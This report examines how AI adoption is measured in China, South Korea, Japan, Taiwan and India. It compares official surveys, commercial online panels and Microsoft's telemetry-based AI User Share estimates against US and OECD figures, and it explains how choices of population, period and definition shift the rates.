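# AI adoption in China, South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and India: who leads, who lags and how it is measured

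## What it means to say a country has adopted AI

AI adoption is the spread of artificial intelligence into ordinary use by people, firms and public bodies. Economists and governments usually measure it by the adoption rate, the share of a defined group, such as adults or companies, that uses any AI in a stated period. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 50% of the population uses AI in some countries, but probably under 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

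China's place in that range depends on the figure used. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 16.4% of Chinese people aged 15 to 64 used generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or code on request), against 31.3% of Americans. TechNode (2026) reported 499 million monthly users of Chinese AI apps in May, roughly 35% of the population, which puts China about level with that US figure. The official count of more than 700 million users by mid-2026, over half the population, puts China far ahead, as reported by 郑 (2026) in *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人！最新报告发布*.

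The second and third comparisons set a Chinese count against Microsoft's estimate for the United States, so they mix two ways of counting. Only the first uses the same method for both countries, and China is among the places where that method is weakest. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that Microsoft's coverage of parts of China is limited, which makes the estimate uncertain. The three numbers could still all be right, because they count different things.

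### Five choices behind every rate

Anyone who publishes an adoption rate must decide whom to count, what qualifies as AI, how much use is enough, what period to cover, and what total to divide by. A hypothetical town of 1,000 people shows how much each choice can change the result. If 260 residents used a chatbot last month, the simplest adoption rate is 26%.

An adoption rate depends on who is counted. Suppose a researcher interviews only the town's 80 office workers, and 56 of them used a chatbot last month. The resulting rate of 70% is correct for office workers but nearly three times too high for the town. Rates also vary by rank. In *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey of government employees in several countries, 84% of supervisors used AI, compared with 68% of everyone else, so a sample with a larger share of supervisors will produce a higher rate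 for the same offices.

The count also depends on what the researcher calls AI. Most people in the town have a phone that unlocks by recognising a face and email with a spam filter, both of which use machine learning. A researcher who lists these in the questionnaire might find 800 users, one who mentions only chatbots finds 260, and one who names a single product might find 150. For example, the Chinese app count above comes from the data firm QuestMobile, which covered apps built around AI and kept them separate from AI plug-ins and from the assistants that phone makers build into their devices, as TechNode notes.

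The share of people who use AI is different from intensity of use, which is how much each person uses it. Suppose 100 of the town's 260 users typed one question and lost interest, while 70 use a chatbot every day. Most published rates count both groups the same way, so a country can have a high rate even if its users use AI very little. Users of the Chinese apps averaged 183 minutes a month in QuestMobile's data, or about six minutes a day.

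The period a survey asks about matters for a similar reason. Of the townspeople, 400 say they have ever used a chatbot, 260 say they have used one in the past month, and 130 say they have used one in the past week. In the public-sector survey, 74% of respondents had used AI in their job at some time, but 63% were current users, because 11% had tried it and stopped. An "ever used" rate includes people who have stopped using AI and does not show how many of them there are.

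Finally, the adoption rate depends on which population the users are divided by. The same 260 users are 26% of all residents and 32.5% of the 800 residents who are online. If 240 of them are among the town's 650 people of working age, the working-age rate is 37%. Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026) gives the official Chinese count for the end of 2025 as 602 million users, or 42.8% of the population. That is 53.5% of the 1.125 billion internet users reported in the same article.

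Journalists do confuse the two. The count of 515 million in June 2025 was 36.5% of China's population of about 1.41 billion and about 46% of its internet users, but TechNode (2025) reported 36.5% as the share of internet users.

Combining these choices can change the adoption rate even more. In the invented town, 7% of residents use a chatbot every day, while the share of office workers who have ever used anything with machine learning in it could be close to 100%.

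### People, workers, firms and production

"AI adoption" can refer to four different things, and a country can be ahead on one and behind on another. A person may ask a chatbot for a recipe at home. A worker may use one to draft a report. A firm may buy or build an AI system and put it into service. AI may also take over a step in production, such as inspecting parts or scheduling machines.

Two invented countries, Northland and Southland, each have 5,900 workers in 100 firms: ten large firms with 500 workers each and ninety small ones with ten each. In Northland, 60% of workers use a chatbot for work on their own phones, mostly without telling anyone, and eight firms have deployed an AI system. In Southland, 20% of workers use a chatbot, but 40 firms have deployed a system, typically bookkeeping software that matches invoices. Northland leads on the share of workers using AI, while Southland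 leads on the share of firms. If three of Northland's eight firms are factories that run AI on the production line, and Southland's 40 are all offices, Northland also leads on the use of AI in production.

Firm size can reverse the ranking again. Suppose Northland's eight adopters are all large firms that together employ 4,000 people, or 68% of its workforce, while Southland's 40 are all small firms that together employ 400, or 7%. Southland is far ahead on a firm-weighted rate, which counts every firm equally, but far behind on an employment-weighted rate, which counts each firm by its number of workers. An economy with a great many tiny firms will tend to appear to lag on a firm-weighted rate, regardless of how many of its big companies use AI.

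In Europe, surveys of workers and firms sometimes give different pictures of AI use. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compares what workers reported in a 2024 survey with what firms reported to the EU's statistical survey that year. Slovenian firms reported using AI at about the same rate as German and Austrian firms, but Slovenian workers reported roughly half as much use as German and Austrian workers. Gaps like this probably arise from AI systems that staff don't see. Gaps in the other direction are consistent with employees using chatbots on their own initiative, which the manager who fills in the firm's form may not know about. Some of the mismatch may also come from definitions, because the workers' figure covers only generative AI and the firms' figure covers AI in general.

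Taiwanese workers may be moving faster on AI than their companies' strategies. *Taiwan outpaces world in AI adoption, but firms lack strategy, Microsoft finds* (Chong, 2026) reports this as Microsoft's view. Microsoft has an interest in that diagnosis because it sells AI systems to companies, but one would expect this pattern where chatbots are cheap and company-wide systems are not.

Even within one country, the measured share of firms using AI can more than double depending on how the question is worded. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, cites research in which 7% of American firms reported using AI to produce goods or services, and 17% reported using it in any business function. A company whose marketing team drafts posts with a chatbot can truthfully answer no to the first question and yes to the second. Castellacci criticizes researchers for treating adopting,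 using, investing in and innovating with AI as the same thing, and for rarely saying which of these their data record. He prefers to count individual applications rather than firms, since one company may run a dozen, some trivial and some central to the business.

The Chinese and American figures for business use of AI cover different sets of firms, so comparing them directly is misleading. According to 郑, the Chinese report behind the 700 million figure also puts AI use among larger manufacturers at over 30%. That figure leaves out small manufacturers and every firm outside manufacturing, while the American figures of 7% and 17% are for firms in general.

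### Generative AI, older machine learning and robots

Firms used AI long before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Castellacci sorts AI into three types. Analytical AI predicts or scores, as when a bank estimates the chance that a payment is fraudulent. Perceptual AI recognises images or sounds, as when a camera picks out a scratched phone casing. Generative AI is the newest type and what most people now mean by "AI".

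The older types of AI are still widely used. In the public-sector survey, generative AI had the most users in every region, but 67% of the South African respondents used perceptive AI and 62% used systems that support decisions. The survey's results are unweighted, so these figures may not hold for South African officials as a whole. A rate that covers only generative AI therefore leaves out the scratch-detecting camera and much of the other AI in a modern factory. "Industrial AI" means AI used in production, whether generative or not, for tasks such as visual inspection, process control, scheduling and guiding robots.

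Using robots is also different from using AI. Most factory robots repeat a movement that an engineer programmed, and need no AI to do it, so a car plant with 500 welding arms may use none. A chemical works may use a trained model to set its temperatures without having any robots. Some robots do use AI, for example to work out from camera images how to grip an unfamiliar part. China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all have large numbers of industrial robots, so treating robot counts as a measure of AI adoption will overstate how much AI they use.

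### Level and growth, total and share

The level of adoption is the current rate, and growth is how fast that rate is rising. Headlines about a country "surging" are nearly always about growth. In Microsoft's series, Japan's rate rose 34%, from 16.7% in the first half of 2025 to 22.5% in the first quarter of 2026. That was one of the three fastest rises anywhere, but Japan still ranked 48th by level.

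Which country's adoption is growing fastest depends on whether growth is measured in percentage points or relative to the starting level. According to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a summary of Microsoft's next update, South Korea grew fastest in points, from 37.1% to 40.6%, while Japan grew fastest in relative terms in the same quarter, from 22.5% to 24.7%. The rise took South Korea to 12th place, as Nam (2026) reports in *S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption*. Japan still trails the United States, where the rate reached 33.0%. The gap between Japan and the United States narrowed from 8.8 points to 8.3, and at half a point a quarter Japan would need about four more years to catch up.

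A low base also makes fast percentage growth easier. China's official count of generative AI users doubled in the first half of 2025, rising by 266 million, according to Xinhua's *China's generative AI users double to 515 mln* (2025). It rose by another 87 million in the second half, or 17%.

Because countries differ in size, one can have more AI users than another but a smaller share of people using AI. Microsoft's estimate for India in early 2026 was 17.6% of people aged 15 to 64. India has close to a billion people of that age, so the estimate implies over 170 million users. The American rate of 31.3% applies to some 220 million people and implies about 70 million users. India thus has more than twice as many users as the United States at little more than half the rate. The United States, in turn, has more users than some smaller countries with higher rates. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption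 in 2025* (2026) describes American use as strong in absolute numbers but ranks the country 24th by share. The total is more useful to a company choosing where to sell, but the share is a better guide to whether a typical person or firm has taken up AI, which is what people generally mean when they ask who leads.

### The five economies and the two yardsticks

A few facts about each economy help in interpreting its figures. The amounts below are rounded, incomes are output per person in US dollars at market exchange rates, and each country has its own definition of a "small or medium-sized" firm.

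China has 1.4 billion people and an income of around $13,000 to $14,000 per person. Manufacturing makes up about a quarter of the economy, and small and medium-sized firms provide most urban jobs. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, so people use domestic services such as Doubao, Qwen and DeepSeek. Over 90% of users relied mainly on Chinese models in mid-2025, according to TechNode. Any measure based mostly on American software is likely to undercount these users.

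South Korea has 52 million people and an income of about $36,000 per person. Manufacturing makes up roughly a quarter of its output. A handful of very large business groups dominate its exports, but smaller firms employ around four in five workers. American AI services are openly available and popular. According to Microsoft, by late 2025 the country had become the second-largest market for paid ChatGPT subscriptions, after the United States.

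Japan has about 123 million people and an income per person in the low to middle $30,000s. Manufacturing makes up about a fifth of the economy, and small and medium-sized firms employ some 70% of workers. American AI services are available there too. Nearly three in ten Japanese are 65 or older, so an adoption rate for people aged 15 to 64 leaves out more of the population than it would elsewhere.

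Taiwan is the smallest of the five, with 23 million people. Income per person is above $35,000 and has been rising quickly because of chip and server exports. Manufacturing is about a third of the economy, the highest share of the five, though smaller firms provide most of the jobs. People in Taiwan can use American AI services. International bodies often leave Taiwan out of their tables, which makes it harder to compare with the other four.

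India has more than 1.4 billion people and an annual income per person below $3,000. Manufacturing is only about an eighth of the economy. Most Indian businesses are tiny and unincorporated, and many consist of an owner working alone. A survey that samples from a register of companies will miss them. Both American and Indian chatbots are available.

This report compares the five economies with the United States and with the average for the OECD, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The United States has 340 million people, an income per person above $80,000 and a manufacturing share of about a tenth. A little under half of its private-sector employees work in firms with fewer than 500 people. The OECD has 38 mostly rich member countries. Most are European, so its average gives a rough idea of how Europe is doing. Of the five economies, only Japan and South Korea are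 members. The United States ranks lower in AI adoption than many people suppose. In early 2026 it was 21st in Microsoft's ranking, far behind the United Arab Emirates at 70.1% and Singapore at 63.4%, so an Asian economy can overtake it and still be well behind the leaders.

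## Surveys that ask people whether they use AI

The simplest way to find out how many people use AI is to ask a sample of the population. The surveyor draws respondents from a sampling frame, a list or pool such as all the phone numbers in a country, and weights the answers so that the sample resembles the population. If people in their twenties make up 30% of the sample but 15% of the population, each of their answers counts as half an answer. The weighted share who say yes is the adoption rate, and multiplying it by the population gives the number of users.

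The way a survey finds its respondents usually matters more than the sample size. Surveys that dial random numbers or pick random addresses give almost everyone a chance of being selected, including people with no interest in technology. Many companies instead use opt-in panels, made up of people who volunteered to take online surveys. These panels tend to overstate chatbot use, because a 65-year-old who fills in web forms for small rewards isn't typical of that age group, and weighting by age doesn't correct for this.

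### China

The official count of 602 million AI users at the end of 2025 comes from the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), the state body that manages China's .cn web addresses. *第57次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026), CNNIC's 57th half-yearly report, describes the method. Interviewers call mobile and landline numbers with random four-digit endings across mainland China and speak to residents aged six and over. CNNIC then weights the answers to match provincial population statistics. It puts the sampling error for a share such as the proportion of people online at no more than 0.64 percentage points at 95% confidence, about what a simple random sample of 15,000 people would give.

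CNNIC counts anyone who has used a generative AI product or service in the past six months, even once. It divides that number by the whole population, including some 63 million children under six, whom it does not interview. Leaving those children out would raise the rate from 42.8% to about 45%.

CNNIC also defines a product broadly. Among users, 86.0% had used an app, 41.4% an assistant built into a phone or other mobile device, and 22.8% a plug-in inside another mobile app. QuestMobile's 499 million leaves out the last two and covers a single month, so it should be well below CNNIC's total. Cheung's *Data Drop*, a report from the research firm Emarketer, forecasts 545.6 million monthly users in 2026, or 38.8% of the population, which is also below CNNIC's total.

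A year earlier, in December 2024, CNNIC's rate was 17.7%, so it rose by 25.2 points over 2025 by CNNIC's own unrounded figures.

The more recent count of over 700 million, from CNNIC's mid-2026 update, is less precise than December's. Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) gives only round minimums for the number of users and their share of the population, and *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (2026), by the Xinhua reporter 王思北, describes the user total as an estimate. The update also covers what people use AI for, but the four usage figures in People's Daily's *截至今年上半年我国生成式人工智能用户规模超7亿人* (2026) match December's to the decimal. CNNIC probably carried them over, so the December edition remains the better source for everything except the total.

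AI use varies widely by age. CNNIC publishes separate age breakdowns for AI users and internet users, and dividing one by the other gives an approximate rate of AI use among internet users in each age group. By this estimate, 78% of internet users under 20 use AI, as do 89% of those in their twenties, 64% in their thirties, 50% in their forties, 28% in their fifties and 18% aged 60 and over. Students make up 30.1% of AI users. The share of AI users aged 40 and over rose from 25.4% to 30.3% in the second half of 2025.

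### South Korea

South Korea's science ministry ran the largest of these surveys, the 2025 Internet Usage Survey, which covered 50,750 people aged three and over in 22,671 households. According to DigitalToday, a South Korean technology news site, 44.5% had ever used generative AI, up from 33.3% a year earlier. The ministry also asked about AI services more broadly, in areas such as housing, transport and education, and 67.0% had used one.

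A survey by the country's media regulator and a state research institute found a lower rate for the same year. Son, a reporter at DigitalToday, gives it as 38.9%, up from 12.3% in 2023 and 24.0% in 2024. The Korea Times' *4 in 10 Koreans use generative AI* describes the sample as 4,324 people aged 18 to 72 who use a smartphone at least once a day. The lower rate is odd, because a sample without small children, the very old or people who rarely use a smartphone should produce a higher rate than the science ministry's.

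The gap between surveys is even wider in Seoul. The science ministry's survey found that 52.8% of Seoul residents had used generative AI, while the Seoul AI Foundation found about four in ten among 5,500 residents, according to The Asia Business Daily's *4 Out of 10 Seoul Residents Use Generative AI*. Different months and wording may explain some of the gap. A reasonable estimate is that around 40% to 45% of South Koreans had used generative AI by 2025. The surveys differ too much for the decimal place in 44.5% to mean much.

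Rates are higher among workers, as expected when children and pensioners are excluded. *Rapid Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Its Productivity Effects*, a Bank of Korea paper by Kim, Oh and Suh (2025), used a household survey whose sample matched the occupational make-up of the population. The bank surveyed 5,512 workers in May and June 2025. Of these, 63.5% had tried generative AI and 51.8% used it for work, according to HRM Asia's *Over half of South Korea's workforce now uses GenAI*.

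The Bank of Korea's comparison with the United States is widely cited. MLex's *Just over half of South Korean workers use generative AI* (2025) repeats that South Korea's 51.8% is about twice the American figure of 26.5%. But the American figure dates from late 2024, roughly half a year before the Korean fieldwork, and use was growing quickly in both countries. Even if American use at work had risen by ten points in that half-year, about as much as overall American use rose in a full year, South Korea would still have been 15 points ahead. South Korea's lead therefore looks real, but it was probably less than twofold.

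### Japan

In Japan, 58.8% of survey respondents had used a generative AI service at least once, up from 26.7% the previous year. The government figure comes from *個人におけるAI利用* (2026), the chapter on individuals in the annual white paper on communications by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

Part of the jump comes from a change in the sample. The ministry previously surveyed only people aged 20 and over, but this time it added 15- to 19-year-olds, 91.7% of whom had used generative AI. Among people aged 20 and over, the rate rose 25.5 points to 52.2%, compared with the 32.1-point rise in the overall figure. This like-for-like rise is almost the same as China's gain over 2025.

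A more basic problem with the 58.8% is that it equals the unweighted average of the rates for six age groups. Teenagers, who cover only five years of age, count as much as people in their fifties, although Japan has about three times as many people in their fifties. Weighting each group by its approximate size lowers the rate to about 54%. The survey also excludes people aged 70 and over, who make up more than a fifth of the population. Within each age group, the published percentages move in steps of about half a point, which implies only around 200 respondents per group.

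Counting only recent users, rather than anyone who has ever used AI, lowers the rate again. Of the Japanese respondents who had ever used generative AI, 5.1% had not used it in the past year and another 9.6% used it less than once a month. That leaves about 50% of all the ministry's respondents using it at least once a month, before any correction for age.

The ministry has a much better sample in its household survey, *令和７年通信利用動向調査の結果（概要）* (2026), for which it posted questionnaires to 40,592 households in August 2025. The summary's list of internet uses includes email and online medical appointments but not generative AI. Adding generative AI as an option in that survey would improve the Japanese figures more than any amount of reweighting.

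For the white paper, the ministry put the same questions to people in the United States, Germany and China. Generative AI had been used by 75.6% of the Americans and Germans and 93.6% of the Chinese. The Chinese figure is not believable as a national rate, because the respondents were evidently much better connected to the internet than most people in China. Of the Chinese respondents in their sixties, 86.5% had used generative AI, whereas CNNIC's data imply about 18% for internet users aged 60 and over, and less for everyone of that age. A third of the Chinese respondents had used a service that generates computer code, but CNNIC's figures put people who generate code with AI at under 5% of the population.

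The gap between Japan and the United States is more reliable than either country's figure, because people in both countries answered the same questions. The gap is large, at 17 points, and Japan also trails in Microsoft's AI User Share, an estimate based on software usage records. But the two national samples may be unrepresentative to different degrees, so the size of the gap could be off by a good deal.

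### Taiwan, India and the online samples

Taiwan's nearest equivalent to CNNIC's work is *2025年台灣網路報告* (2025), which National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University carried out for the Taiwan Network Information Center (TWNIC). Its English summary, *2025 Taiwan Internet Report* (2025), covers topics including how the framing of a warning affects people's vigilance about misinformation and privacy breaches, and public support for combining AI regulation with education. The comparison below does not include a rate for Taiwan.

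The Indian figure in the comparison comes from a commercial survey of online adults, so it is much weaker evidence than the official Chinese and South Korean figures. S&P Global's *China leads the charge in GenAI adoption in Asia-Pacific* (2026) reports that 86% of respondents in India said they use AI tools, compared with 89% in China and 79% in South Korea.

In South Korea, commercial surveys can give much higher figures than official ones. S&P Global's figure is 79%, compared with the science ministry's 44.5%. S&P Global's survey is a year newer and leaves out people who are offline, but only about 5% of South Koreans are. *Three Out of Four Use AI*, in The Asia Business Daily, gives 74% from a commercial survey closer in time to the ministry's, which covered 3,148 mobile phone users aged 14 and over in late 2025. That survey asked about AI services in general, for which the ministry's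 rate was 67.0%, so the wording may explain much of the gap between 74% and 44.5%.

Online samples seem to include too many keen users, as well as too many AI users overall. In S&P Global's sample, 34% of South Korean AI users pay for at least one tool. The science ministry's paid subscription rate was 7.9%, which is equivalent to about 18% of users even if it is a share of everybody.

Microsoft estimates that 17.6% of Indians aged 15 to 64 used generative AI in early 2026. That would be consistent with S&P Global's figure of 86% of online adults only if about a fifth of working-age Indians were online, and the true share is far higher. Microsoft may well be missing some Indian users, but S&P Global's respondents are probably more urban and educated than India's internet users as a whole. Multiplying 86% by the number of Indians online would therefore probably overstate how many use AI.

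### Comparison with the OECD and the United States

Across the OECD, 36.8% of individuals used generative AI in 2025, according to OECD data cited by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington. OECD statisticians found that use differed most by age, with a gap of 53.6 percentage points between age groups, compared with about 21 points for education and for income and 4.2 for gender. Three-quarters of students used generative AI, compared with 41.1% of people in work and 12.5% of retired and other inactive people.

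A survey that excludes pensioners, as the main American one does, will therefore report a much higher rate of AI use. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis reported in November 2025 that 54.6% of working-age adults used generative AI, up about ten percentage points in a year, as cited in China Innovation Watch's *China Gen-AI Market Insights April 2026* (2026).

| Place | Source and date | People counted | Use counted | Rate |
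|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | CNNIC, December 2025 | Whole population | Past six months | 42.8% |
| South Korea | Science ministry, 2025, from DigitalToday | Aged 3 and over | Ever | 44.5% |
| Japan | Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, fiscal 2025 | Aged 15 to 69, age groups counted equally | Ever | 58.8% |
| India | S&P Global, 2026 | Online adults | Past year | 86% |
| OECD | OECD database, 2025, from ITIF | Individuals | During 2025 | 36.8% |
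| United States | St. Louis Fed, November 2025, from China Innovation Watch | Working-age adults | Any use | 54.6% |

Ranking these places by the last column puts India first and China second to last, mostly because of who was eligible to answer. The online sample is at the top, the samples without old people are in the middle, and the broadest samples are at the bottom.

### China's 602 million on three bases

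The American figure of 54.6% and the Chinese figure of 42.8% are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of working-age adults and the second is a share of the whole population. China Innovation Watch, a newsletter on Chinese technology, compares them anyway and concludes that China is behind.

China's 602 million AI users make up 42.8% of its population of about 1,405 million, nearly 12 points below the American figure. They make up 53.5% of its 1,125 million internet users, one point below the same American figure.

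The base closest to the American one is people aged 15 to 64, of whom China has about 970 million. Dividing China's 602 million users by that number gives 62%, seven points above the American figure, but this overstates China's rate because it excludes children and pensioners from the population while still counting those who use AI.

CNNIC does not publish the number of users aged 15 to 64, so it has to be estimated. Its tables show that 159 million users (26.4%) are under 20 and 31 million are 60 or older. If half of the users under 20 are at least 15, and half of those 60 or older are under 65, about 95 million users fall outside the range. The remaining 507 million would be 52% of people aged 15 to 64, about two points behind the United States.

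| Base for China | Users (millions) | People (millions) | Rate | Against 54.6% in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 602 | 1,405 | 42.8% | 12 points behind |
| Internet users | 602 | 1,125 | 53.5% | 1 point behind |
| Aged 15 to 64, counting users of every age | 602 | 970 | 62% | 7 points ahead |
| Aged 15 to 64, counting only users of that age (assumed) | 507 | 970 | 52% | 2 points behind |

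The assumption about teenagers affects the estimate most. China's rate is about 50% if a third of the users under 20 are 15 or older, and about 55% if two-thirds are. CNNIC's tables also allow a check without this assumption. People aged 20 to 59 make up 68.5% of AI users and 66.4% of internet users, so about 55% of internet users that age use generative AI. The rate for everyone that age would be a little lower, since some are offline.

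Based on these surveys, working-age people in China and the United States were about equally likely to use generative AI in late 2025. The difference between the countries is smaller than the uncertainty in the assumption, and the two surveys also differ in method and date.

The mid-2026 count doesn't clearly show which country is ahead. If the age mix of users stayed the same, 700 million users would mean that about 61% of people aged 15 to 64 use AI. That shouldn't be compared with an American figure from 2025, because the American rate would also have reached about 60% by mid-2026 if it rose ten points a year.

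### What people use AI for

In CNNIC's December 2025 survey, 76.0% of generative AI users in China had it answer questions, 47.8% made or edited images or video with it, and 37.6% worked on text. It was used for work summaries, meeting minutes or slides by 32.5%, and for entertainment by 30.1%. Only 10.8%, or about 65 million people, used it to generate code.

CNNIC's results aren't comparable with OpenAI's finding that 49% of ChatGPT conversations consisted of asking questions, although China Innovation Watch uses it to call the Chinese and American patterns nearly identical. CNNIC counted people, who could name several purposes each, while OpenAI counted conversations and assigned each one a single purpose. Someone who asks one question a month and writes code every day would be in CNNIC's 76.0%, but almost none of that person's conversations would be in OpenAI's 49%.

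Japan's ministry asked all respondents, including non-users, what they used AI for, so its percentages are lower. Getting help to understand information was also the most common purpose in Japan, with 33.7% doing this regularly, compared with 20.1% for writing or proofreading documents and 4.9% for programming or data processing. Among 15- to 19-year-olds, 55.3% regularly used AI to understand information.

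S&P Global's online samples suggest that Indian users use AI more for work tasks, though the same caution about who answered applies. In India, 64% of AI users wrote or edited emails, CVs or reports with it, against 48% in China and 25% in South Korea. S&P Global suggests that some South Korean employers look down on CVs written with AI. The figures for code were 39% in India, 16% in China and 13% in South Korea. The Chinese figure is not far above CNNIC's 10.8%, so the online sample seems to distort the number of AI users more than what they use AI for.

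## Estimates from software and app traffic

Microsoft estimates the AI User Share, the percentage of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI, from telemetry, the usage records that Windows computers send back to the company. Unlike survey results, these estimates don't depend on what people remember, but they still depend on who agrees to share their data. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which covers 147 economies. China, South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and India all have enough data for their own estimates, whereas many small or poor countries are given the average for their region.

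Microsoft's data comes mainly from Windows desktops and tablets, so the company has to infer what people do on phones and Macs. This is a particular drawback in most of Asia, where a great deal of AI use happens on phones.

### From Windows visits to a national rate

Misra and colleagues sum up the calculation as a product of three numbers:

AI User Share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a desktop device × mobile factor

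Microsoft starts its estimate by counting the Windows users in a country who visited any of 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and its own Copilot. A single visit is enough to be counted, according to Our World in Data.

Microsoft leaves out anyone with less than 90 minutes of recorded activity in a month, counting all activity and not just AI use. Many of the people excluded do most of their computing on another device, so they would look like non-users even if they used AI there. Leaving them out raises the rate. Suppose Microsoft has records for 1,000 people, of whom 250 visited an AI service. If 200 of the 1,000 fall below the threshold and only ten of those visited an AI service, excluding them raises the rate from 25% (250 of 1,000) to 30% (240 of 800).

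In parts of Europe, the vast majority of Windows users refuse to send diagnostic data. Where the opt-in rate (the share of users who send data) is below the global average, Microsoft blends the country's own rate with the global one:

blended rate = (1 − r) × global rate + r × national rate

Here r is the country's opt-in rate divided by the global average opt-in rate. Suppose a country's opt-in rate is half the average, so r is 0.5. If 10% of its observed users visit AI services, compared with 20% globally, its blended rate is 15%. A country with the same opt-in rate where 30% of observed users visit AI services would have a blended rate of 25%. Blending reduces the gap between the two countries from 20 points to 10.

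Blending a country's figure with the global rate makes sense when the sample is small, but it hides real differences between countries. It can also raise a country's figure when the global rate rises, even if nothing has changed in that country. Microsoft's country tables don't give opt-in rates, so outsiders can't tell which of the five economies' figures it blended, or by how much.

The next step is to get from Windows users to the whole working-age population. Microsoft takes the number of Windows devices active in a month and divides it by Windows' share of PCs and tablets, which comes from the web analytics firm StatCounter. This gives the total number of PCs and tablets of all makes. Dividing that total by the working-age population gives a device ratio, which Microsoft converts into a factor:

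device factor = 0.1 + 0.9 × (country's ratio − lowest ratio) ÷ (90th-percentile ratio − lowest ratio)

The country with the fewest devices per person gets a factor of 0.1, and a country at the 90th percentile gets 1. Misra and colleagues describe this factor as the share of people who have a desktop device, but it measures device ownership relative to other countries. If the country at the 90th percentile had 0.8 devices per person, the formula would still treat everyone there as having one.

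Microsoft multiplies the blended rate by the device factor to get the share of people who use AI on a desktop. It then multiplies that share by the country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic, also from StatCounter, to estimate the share who use AI on a phone. If the traffic ratio is more than 1.8 times the regional average, Microsoft uses the regional average instead. The phone estimate assumes that people split their AI use between phones and computers as they do their other internet use, which Misra and colleagues acknowledge is hard to check.

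Some people use AI on both kinds of device, so adding the two shares would count them twice. Microsoft subtracts an estimate of the overlap:

AI User Share = desktop share + mobile share − (desktop share × mobile share)

The last term would be correct if people who use AI on a computer were just as likely as other people to use it on a phone.

### One invented country

Suppose a country called Midland has 10 million working-age people and 3.5 million active Windows devices. Windows runs on 70% of its PCs and tablets, and Midland's opt-in rate is half the global average. The global rate is 20%, the lowest device ratio anywhere is 0.1, and the ratio at the 90th percentile is 1.0. Midland's mobile web traffic is 1.5 times its desktop traffic.

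| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Active Windows users who visited a listed service | Observed | 28% |
| Blend with the global rate | 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 28% | 24% |
| Devices per person | 3.5 million ÷ 0.7 ÷ 10 million | 0.5 |
| Device factor | 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.5 − 0.1) ÷ (1.0 − 0.1) | 0.5 |
| Desktop share | 24% × 0.5 | 12% |
| Mobile share | 12% × 1.5 | 18% |
| Overlap | 12% × 18% | 2.2% |
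| AI User Share | 12% + 18% − 2.2% | 27.8% |

Midland's estimate is 27.8%, or about 2.8 million people. More than half of it comes from phones, which Microsoft did not observe. With a traffic ratio of 2 instead of 1.5, the same Windows data would give 33%.

The formula probably underestimates how many people use AI on both a desktop and a phone, because people who use a chatbot at their desk are more likely than others to have one on their phone. Misra and colleagues say this could make the estimate slightly too high. But if every desktop user in Midland also used AI on a phone, the correct total there would be 18%, almost ten points below the estimate.

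The device and mobile factors usually change slowly, though, so a sharp rise over a few months most likely comes from the Windows data. The series is therefore better for tracking the direction of change within a country than for measuring the exact level. Its levels are also low compared with surveys. Microsoft's 28.3% for the United States in the second half of 2025 is about half the 54.6% in the St. Louis Fed's survey. One likely reason is that the 19 services don't include AI features inside other products, such as the summaries at the top of search results.

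### Results for the five economies

Microsoft has published four sets of estimates, the latest on 21 September 2026. Press reports of that release by IT之家, Nam and 조 (2026, *MS “韓 생성형 AI 사용률 40% 첫 돌파…세계 12위로 상승*) cover the leaders and the fastest risers but don't give figures for Taiwan, India or China. The earlier columns come from Microsoft.

| Economy | First half 2025 | Second half 2025 | First quarter 2026 | Second quarter 2026 |
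|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 25.9% | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| Taiwan | 26.4% | 28.4% | 31.8% | – |
| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Japan | 16.7% | 19.1% | 22.5% | 24.7% |
| India | 14.2% | 15.7% | 17.6% | – |
| China | 15.4% | 16.3% | 16.4% | – |
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |

In the first half of 2025, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States were within half a percentage point of one another. Microsoft gives no margin of error, and its estimates rest on too many assumptions for a gap that small to be meaningful. A year later South Korea was 7.6 points ahead of the United States. It had climbed from 25th place to 12th, and Nam notes that its increase was the largest among major economies for three quarters in a row. The scaling factors are unlikely to explain a rise of about 15 points in a year, so South Korean use very probably did grow much faster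 than American use. South Korea is still far behind the United Arab Emirates, which leads at 73.3%, according to 조.

Taiwan has stayed level with the United States throughout, never more than half a point ahead. Because it already matched the United States in early 2025, its position depends less on one year of rapid growth than South Korea's does.

Japan has been gaining on the United States but remains well behind. Microsoft also cites activity on GitHub, its site for storing and sharing code. Japanese developers uploaded 129% more code changes there in early 2026 than a year before, compared with 78% more worldwide. This fits with fast growth in the use of AI coding tools, but it doesn't show how many developers use them, since a few people running AI agents can produce a huge number of uploads.

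India's low rate partly reflects how many people are offline. Misra and colleagues also divide each country's rate by the share of its population with internet access. This raises India's figure for early 2025 from 14.2% to 20.1%, compared with 19.1% for Japan and 16.7% for China. The Indian estimate is less reliable than the Japanese one because relatively few Indians own a PC, and those who do are more likely than other Indians to be students or office workers. Microsoft has to use data from this group to estimate how hundreds of millions of people use AI on their phones. PC owners probably use AI more than people who only have a phone, which would make the estimate too high. The cap on the mobile factor could make it too low if it applies to India.

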